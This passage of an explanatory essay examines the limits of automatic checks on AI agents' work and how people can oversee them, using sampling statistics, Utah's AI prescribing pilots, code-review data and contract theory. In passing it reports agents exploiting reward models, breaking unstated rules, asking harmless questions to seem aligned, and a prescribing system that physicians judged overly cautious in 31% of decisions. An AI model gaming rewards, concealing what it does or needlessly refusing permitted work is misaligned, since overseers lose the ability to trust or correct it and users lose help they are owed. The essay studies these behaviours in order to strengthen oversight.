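| Which stories readers upvote | 57% |

Across the fields, expert selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in a decision. The manager is one person with definite views on tact, so her preferences may be easier to describe than a crowd's, though the study has no tasks like hers.

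The gap affects which work a checker would choose. When the written criteria and the trained model picked different papers from a group as likely to be cited most, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, the ratio was only 1.4.

### What the percentages leave out

In this formula, 100% stands for everything the trained model can predict, which is less than everything people want. An AUC of 0.792 means that the model puts about one pair of stories in five in the wrong order. Some of those errors reflect chance or personal taste, and others may reflect shared preferences that the model failed to learn. If a better model reached an AUC of 0.9, the share recovered by the same criteria would drop from 57% to 41%.

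The trained model may also score well partly by learning irrelevant patterns, for example that stories posted at a certain time of day get more votes. Spangher and colleagues looked for such patterns and removed their influence, which lowered the model's AUC for the short stories towards an estimated 0.73. They expect written criteria to reach at most 0.668, so the share would be about 73%. Their own estimate for the task is lower, at 57–66%, so the range is wide even for this carefully studied case.

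The figures for programs need even more caution. Spangher and colleagues warn that of the 940 program checks behind their results, only 17 test whether something is true of the work. All 17 run tests on changes to code. Another 918 measure surface features, such as length, layout or vocabulary. One of these is meant to assess a story's plot, but it rewards length, the number of paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay frequent after the opening third. A program like this can help predict upvotes because better stories tend to have such features, but nobody should use it to accept stories, since several pages of nonsense could satisfy it.

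Spangher and colleagues therefore built stricter checks wherever they could, but these hardly helped. In one set of mathematics solutions, a program could compare the final answer with an answer key 46% of the time. This didn't improve the predictions, because the way a solution was written already showed whether its answer was right. For press releases, a program could compare the stated revenue and profits with official filings in only 0.6% of cases.

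A check may be essential even if it doesn't help predict which result people will prefer. Suppose the manager chooses between ten merges that all keep every order. Checking the orders wouldn't help predict which merge she will prefer, yet she would reject any merge that lost some. Similarly, newspaper editors verify articles before publishing them, so checking the facts again would reveal little difference between popular and unpopular articles, but readers still want the facts to be right. The 13% at the bottom of the range is therefore a poor guide to how much programs matter for acceptance.

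### What checkable style rules add

Programs can easily check some of what people want from code beyond that it works. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 style rules, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function, and wrote an exact verifier for each. They added the rules to two existing sets of programming tasks and tested 31 models. When a task came with five rules, even the best models followed all five only about half the time.

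To find out whether this matters to users, they turned to LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. More than 800,000 votes on programming questions give each model a rating. Zhong and colleagues combined their two measurements into one score:

score = α × rule-following + (1 − α) × working code

They then looked for the weight α that made the combined score track the ratings most closely. For everyday programming tasks, the best weight on rule-following was 40% when they compared the sizes of the scores and ratings, and 70% when they compared only the order of the models. A mixture always tracked the ratings better than either measurement alone. Rule-following was the better single predictor for everyday tasks, and working code was better for competition problems.

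The 40% and 70% are weights that depend partly on how much the models differ on each measurement, so they can't be read as shares of what users want. The two results differ because they address slightly different questions. The comparison uses ratings of whole models, so it can't show that any particular voter chose an answer for its style. Models that follow such rules may be more careful in general, and voters, who never saw the 30 rules, may have noticed that care. Still, exact checks of style added information about human preference that tests of whether code works didn't provide, and they take little compute to run.

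### From single fields to work as a whole

None of these studies measures how much of what people want escapes automatic checks across all kinds of work. Spangher and colleagues chose fields in which people judge texts and leave a record of their choices. Much other work, such as nursing or repairing lifts, produces neither a text nor a public vote. METR and Cognition studied programming, which has unusually good tests. Counts of written rules don't measure the overall share either, because they leave out whatever nobody wrote down.

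GDPval, with its 44 occupations, comes closest to a broad sample. The calculation used for the stories can be adapted to its agreement rates, which were 65.7% between the automatic grader and experts and 70.8% between experts:

(65.7 − 50) ÷ (70.8 − 50) ≈ 75%

By this rough measure, a model judge reaches about three quarters of the agreement that experts have with each other. But the grader only chose the better of two pieces of work, and both might have been unacceptable. GDPval also covers work that ends in a file, such as a report or a spreadsheet, so the 75% is weak evidence about how an agent should treat the people it deals with along the way, and no evidence about whether its work causes trouble a month later.

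Averaging the available percentages wouldn't produce a better estimate, because a share of requirements can't be averaged with a share of predictable votes, any more than the manager's 64% and 92% can. A company could make its own estimate for one kind of work by having staff review a random sample of results that passed every check and record how many they reject and why. They would review some results twice to see how often they disagree with themselves.

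### Whether the gap will close

One view is that some of what people want will always escape automatic checks because people know more than they can put into words. Spangher and colleagues give this view some support. Increasing the number of criteria for short stories from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that adding more criteria would never raise it above 0.668. Better wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 on any task, and a better judge at most about 0.03.

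They also asked two people to describe what the texts with the largest gaps had in common. The two often mentioned clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. These qualities are hard to define, and whether an idea is new depends on what everyone else has already written. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this sort of understanding collective tacit knowledge. A group holds it jointly and keeps changing it, so a written rule soon goes out of date. For example, if every applicant learned that a committee likes surprising turns and started using them, the committee would come to expect them.

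Adding rules doesn't necessarily make people's verdicts more consistent, either. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Additional rules had not increased agreement, but the inspectors agreed more often when they reviewed each other's work.

The other view is that the remainder will shrink as models and criteria improve. The study took its criteria from automatic searches and existing collections, and no expert wrote any for it. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and similar work on short stories might exceed 0.668. Spangher and colleagues had also expected humour to be among the hardest fields, but criteria such as "misdirection and reveal" recovered about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes. They think this worked because the model judge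 had already learned a good deal about what people find funny. Short criteria can be enough when the judge has learned the subject, so better judges could allow more preferences to be written as criteria.

Neither view quite fits the numbers, because Spangher and colleagues measured a gap between two automatic methods. The trained model captures preferences that the written criteria miss, so preferences that people can't put into words may still be predictable automatically. For the manager, a reward model trained on her past choices might detect the tone she likes even if no rubric could describe it. But she couldn't explain its score to the sales team, the score would have no natural pass mark, and an agent could learn to exploit the model's weaknesses. Better models could also widen the measured gap if they learn unspoken preferences faster than people find words for them.

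Standards also change. Cognition made FrontierCode harder just as models were getting better at it, and METR expects maintainers' standards to shift as agents write more of the code. When agents reliably produce working programs, users start to care about how easy those programs are to maintain. A percentage measured this year may be based on a standard people no longer use.

Automatic checks seem most likely to catch more of the objections that people can state once they have seen the fault, such as the split warning messages. FrontierCode has already turned many of these into checks. Lu and colleagues expect a maintainer to approve any change that meets all of a task's criteria. To test how much the criteria still miss, maintainers could review such changes alongside human ones without knowing who wrote them, as they did for METR. If they accepted both equally often, the criteria would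 have captured nearly everything that affects a maintainer's decision. If they still rejected many more of the agents' changes, their reasons would show which objections the criteria had missed, and whether anyone could have written them down in advance.

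## Overseeing the part that no check covers

Maintainers can turn many of their objections into criteria, but only after somebody notices each fault. The manager also depends on people to notice faults, because no program can determine whether every merged record belongs to one customer, or whether the salesman's private spreadsheet still works. Somebody has to look at some of the results, and she has to decide which ones, when and how closely.

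### Seven forms of oversight

| Form of oversight | What it catches | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an irreversible act | Faults that a person can see in the plan or draft | The agent waits for a person | The person approves out of habit |
| Full review | Visible faults in any result | A person's time for every result | Reviewers tire or fall behind |
| Random sampling | Common faults, including kinds nobody expected | Time for the sample | It misses most rare faults |
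| Review triggered by doubt | Cases that the agent or a checker recognises as difficult | Time for the flagged cases | A confident mistake raises no flag |
| Trial period with undo | Faults that people notice in everyday work | Keeping the old state | The effects spread, or nobody looks in time |
| Later outcomes | Faults that show only in use, such as failed invoices | The harm has already happened | Nobody traces the harm back to the agent |
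| Liability | Nothing directly, but it gives someone a reason to look and may compensate the victim | Insurance and disputes | The victim doesn't know or can't prove the cause |

Approval suits the email, because nobody can unsend it and the manager can read it in under a minute. But if the agent asks her to approve the 412 merges one at a time, she will probably be clicking without reading long before the end. A backup protects her better there, as long as someone notices a wrong merge while it is still easy to undo. Having the agent ask for review when it is in doubt takes little of her time, but an agent that matches people by name and email address would never flag a father and son who share both.

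Whether to review everything depends on the costs. Suppose, as before, that it takes ten minutes to look at one merge and four hours to repair a wrong one later. Suppose also that a reviewer notices 80% of the wrong merges. Reviewing all of them saves time if the share that is wrong exceeds:

10 ÷ (0.8 × 240) ≈ 5%

The manager doesn't know that share, but she can estimate it from a sample.

### What a clean sample proves

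Suppose she reviews 100 randomly chosen merges and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all merges is wrong, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^100. At p = 3%, this is about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 3%. In general, for n results without a fault, the highest rate she can't rule out is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Results reviewed, all without fault | Fault rate could still be up to |
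|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours. If she finds one fault among 100 results, the limit rises from 3% to 4.7%.

These limits assume that reviewers notice every fault. If a reviewer notices 80% of faults, she needs 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 reviewed merges with no fault found to be confident that the fault rate is below 5%, the level at which full review becomes worth the time. If a wrong merge took forty hours to repair, full review would be worth the time at a fault rate of just 0.5%, and she would need 750 such merges.

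A sample is much worse at finding particular faults. If five merges are wrong and she reviews a tenth of the total, the probability that she sees at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

With the 80% reviewer, the chance of finding at least one wrong merge falls to 34%. Even a perfect reviewer would have to review 45% of the merges to have a 95% chance. After finding one, she would still have to search for the other four. But if 50 merges were wrong, a tenth of the merges would almost certainly include at least one of them. Sampling is therefore useful for learning that an agent often makes mistakes, but unreliable for preventing a rare disaster.

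She should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor her staff can take extra care over the merges that someone will read. She can also review extra cases from a risky group, but she has to leave them out of the estimate. The estimate applies only to the agent that did the work, so if she switches to a new model, she has to start counting again.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

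A pilot in Utah combines several of these forms and relaxes them in stages. The state allows the company Nolla Health to have an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne and ends on 5 October 2027. The system must choose from preapproved treatments.

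| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | Review every decision after the system has issued the prescription |
| Later patients | Check a weekly sample |

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives further details from the company. Two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions. The later sample is 10% a month, which is consistent with weekly checks if they add up to 10%. Physicians also review every case that the system escalated or in which a patient had a side effect. Each move to a stage with less oversight requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

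By the sampling formula, if none of 100 patients in the pilot suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be up to 3%. With 500 patients, it could be up to 0.6%. The pilot would expose a system that often harms people, but might well miss one that rarely does. That risk seems tolerable for acne cream, though it wouldn't be for heart medication.

If reviewers check every reported side effect, they need the random sample only to find faults that patients don't report. Some of these could still matter, for example if the system prescribed a cream and ignored a suspicious mole in the same photograph.

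Agreement with physicians is a less strict standard than it sounds, as shown by an earlier Utah pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians still had to approve every renewal. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information about a case, a second physician reviewed it. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals.

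The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise it. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

The system declined to renew the other 28%. Physicians considered 31% of the decisions it passed to them on clinical grounds overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more, which would save physicians' time but could let through some renewals that a physician ought to see.

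In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That is a good answer for the current stage, but the board was worried about later stages, when the system acts independently. For those, the department relies on monthly reports, random sampling and its power to cancel the pilot.

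Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" in such designs. However, ordinary review may not be thorough either. Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians who approve refills from a queue with little attention to each patient's recent test results, though it concedes that national data are limited. The department has a stake in this comparison, but it is the right one to make, because what patients lose in the later stages depends on how carefully physicians reviewed refills before.

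Liability still applies throughout. In a similar agreement with a company called Legion, the state waives some licensing enforcement but no liability or legal remedies if a patient is harmed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that such agreements can also provide for restitution to users and civil fines. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its system, which gives the insurer its own reason to ask how often the system makes mistakes, since it may have to pay for them.

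### When work outpaces reviewers

Every form of review assumes that reviewers have time. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per programmer within a year, with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the records of 802 programmers there, up to April 2026. The company roughly reached its goal, and the way it reviewed code changed:

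| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 100 | 310 |
| Number of people reviewing | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that any other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows are relative to early 2025. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that went through without a reviewer's comment rose from about 61 to about 245. People wrote more comments in total, but the number of changes grew faster.

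The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat. This could mean that the AI reviewers were an adequate replacement, that human reviewers had never caught much, or that faults hadn't surfaced yet. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals don't capture incidents or code that is hard to maintain. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, so its gains in output are probably above average.

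Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI projects on GitHub, a second person reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes by programmers who run fleets of agents. The agents explain only part of this difference, because only about 50% of these programmers' changes were reviewed by a second person in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

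*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an economic explanation. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task. Verifying the result costs more when experts are scarce or when it takes a long time to find out whether the work was good. Suppose a report costs €100 to write and €20 to check. If an agent can write it for €1, checking goes from a sixth of the total cost to 95% of it. Skipping the check would then save a company nearly the whole cost of the report and make competitors that still check look expensive.

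This is a theoretical model and doesn't measure how often companies skip checks, though the software company's records fit it. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini also worries that companies may eventually have fewer people who can review work, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors and AI is taking over much of the junior work.

### Why reviewers miss faults

A reviewer with enough time can still go wrong by trusting the machine too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on this tendency, called automation bias, and describes two kinds of error. A person can follow bad advice, which is an error of commission, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. For example, if the agent flags twenty doubtful merges, the manager may check only those twenty and miss the father and son it merged without flagging.

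The bias gets worse when correcting an error takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work and when they viewed AI more favourably. A review screen on which "approve" takes one click and "reject" requires a written explanation will therefore get too many approvals.

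Asking the agent to explain itself can backfire. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong answers, but they help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. For example, an agent that has matched two records can give the reviewer something to check by linking to two orders with the same delivery signature, rather than writing a persuasive paragraph about why the records "clearly match."

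People also rely less on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. But *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that people rated such designs less favourably than ones that took little effort, so a company that chooses its review software by user satisfaction may choose the wrong product.

A reviewer who sees only the finished product can't detect some faults. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output alone. The agent never completed a full task, because many different faults in the code could produce the same output and the feedback couldn't identify which one had. The manager would have the same problem if she saw only the new customer list, so she needs the old records beside it to judge a merge.

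### Whether AI can help people judge

In a survey of programmers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts deserved attention. The second use is riskier because a person may never read a faulty part that the AI ranks low.

An experiment with court cases provides some of the best evidence that AI can help human reviewers. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people who reviewed debt cases alone with people who had an AI assistant that cited passages from the documents. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%. Errors about the debtor's address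 fell by 48%, and errors about the balance owed fell by 62%. Users' confidence rose only slightly, in line with their accuracy. The answers to these factual questions are in the case file, so citations let reviewers check the assistant quickly.

AI critics can also search for faults that people might miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, while all of them together found 93. The panels of model judges discussed earlier gained little from extra members because they shared each other's mistakes. Pooling works better here because an error needs to be spotted by only one critic, without a vote. However, pooling also adds up the critics' false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

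All seven errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Automatic critics may therefore, like human reviewers, find it hard to notice what is missing. A checklist of what a complete result must contain would help both.

False alarms also appear in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but the human's points were correct 92.3% of the time, 6–10 percentage points more often than the AI reviewers' points. Roughly one AI criticism in six was therefore wrong, and someone who knew the subject had to work out which.

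A person who lacks that knowledge might do better by judging a debate in which AI systems defend opposing answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, while a single AI adviser only made people more confident. The manager faces the same risk when an agent explains its own merges, because that agent is a single adviser.

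When weaker AI models acted as judges, some became more accurate and others less. In panels of identical models, wrong positions were at least as persuasive as right ones. Debate looks promising for supporting a human reviewer, but these results don't justify replacing the reviewer with a weaker model.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

Employers also give people incomplete instructions, yet few review everything their staff do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses research on contracts to explain why this works. A complete contract would specify a worker's duties and pay in every possible situation. In practice nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, thinking through even the likely ones takes effort, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because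 they expect to know more later. Even a simple order for peas leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop.

Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it over. The worker will walk around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows the contract has implied terms. Courts and shared customs supply these terms, and both sides can predict them fairly well. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

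Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think developers can solve the problem by giving agents a list of human norms, because what is right depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients' community considers it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will require agents to consult sources of norms outside their own reward.

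The worker knows what others would expect and has a reason to care, while an agent may lack that knowledge or that reason. Language models have given agents more of the knowledge since 2018, as the experiments with unstated requirements showed. But in another experiment, when the instruction left out the restrictions, agents broke a rule in every run they finished. A new employee in doubt would have asked a colleague or opened the staff handbook.

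A company could similarly give its agents house rules that apply to every task unless the user says otherwise. For example, a rule could forbid agents to write to customers or delete anything they can't restore. These rules would be incomplete too, so someone would need the authority to interpret them, as a judge does. If the company records each decision, later agents can look it up. The manager's ruling that the two David Browns are father and son is a small precedent of this kind. A model could make minor rulings, though it might share the agent's misunderstanding.

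A human worker's reason to care is harder to reproduce in an agent. An agent has no savings to pay for a broken vase, and it won't lose a job if it loses a customer. Penalties have to fall on the company that uses or sells the agent, which can then restrict or replace it. Penalties work only if someone notices the harm and can trace it, so liability depends on the logs and reviews that it is supposed to encourage.

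Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest watching when an agent asks for help. An agent whose goals differ from a person's should lose more by letting that person overrule it, so willingness to ask might be a sign of good alignment. But counting questions isn't enough to judge alignment, because an agent could ask about harmless matters and stay silent about the rest. The manager would learn more from whether the agent asked about the email's recipients than from ten questions about the format of its report.

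### A plan for the customer records

The programs check the seven requirements that they can. For the rest, the manager could arrange the following:

| When | What people do | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the live merge | The accounts department runs its invoicing program on a merged copy | Damage outside the database |
| Before the email goes out | The manager reads the text and the list of recipients | A tactless or misleading message |
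| In the week after the merge | Sales staff review every merge of records with different phone numbers, and 75 others at random | Two customers merged into one |
| For 90 days | The company keeps the backup and a list of the old records behind each merged one | Mistakes that someone notices late |
| At the end of each month | The accounts department compares failed invoices for merged and unmerged customers | Faults that show only in use |

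The list of old records matters as much as the backup. If a customer complains after six weeks, restoring the whole backup would erase six weeks of orders, but a programmer can use the list to separate out that customer's records. Ninety days also covers at least two rounds of monthly invoices.

The sales staff should see the old records and give their own verdict before they see the agent's. Marking a merge wrong should take no more clicks than marking it right. If they find even one wrong merge in the random 75, the manager can no longer be confident that the fault rate is below 5%. She should then look for other merges with the same cause and consider reviewing them all.

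One named person should be responsible for each row, including the decision to stop. The company's contract with the agent's supplier should specify who pays if a fault in the agent causes a loss. Without these arrangements, the reviews are likely to lapse in the first busy month, although the arrangements don't find mistakes themselves.

If the merge becomes a nightly task, the manager can relax the plan in stages, as in Utah. At first, someone approves each merge before it reaches the live database. After 75 correct merges in a row, they review every merge the next morning for a month, then check a weekly sample. A serious fault, a new model or a changed rule for duplicates sends the task back to the first stage.

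She also has to test her reviewers, because the 80% catch rate was only an assumption. A colleague can slip some deliberately wrong merges into the review queue, on a copy of the database, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, a sample in which they find no errors has to contain 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = 120 merges instead of 75 to support the same conclusion.
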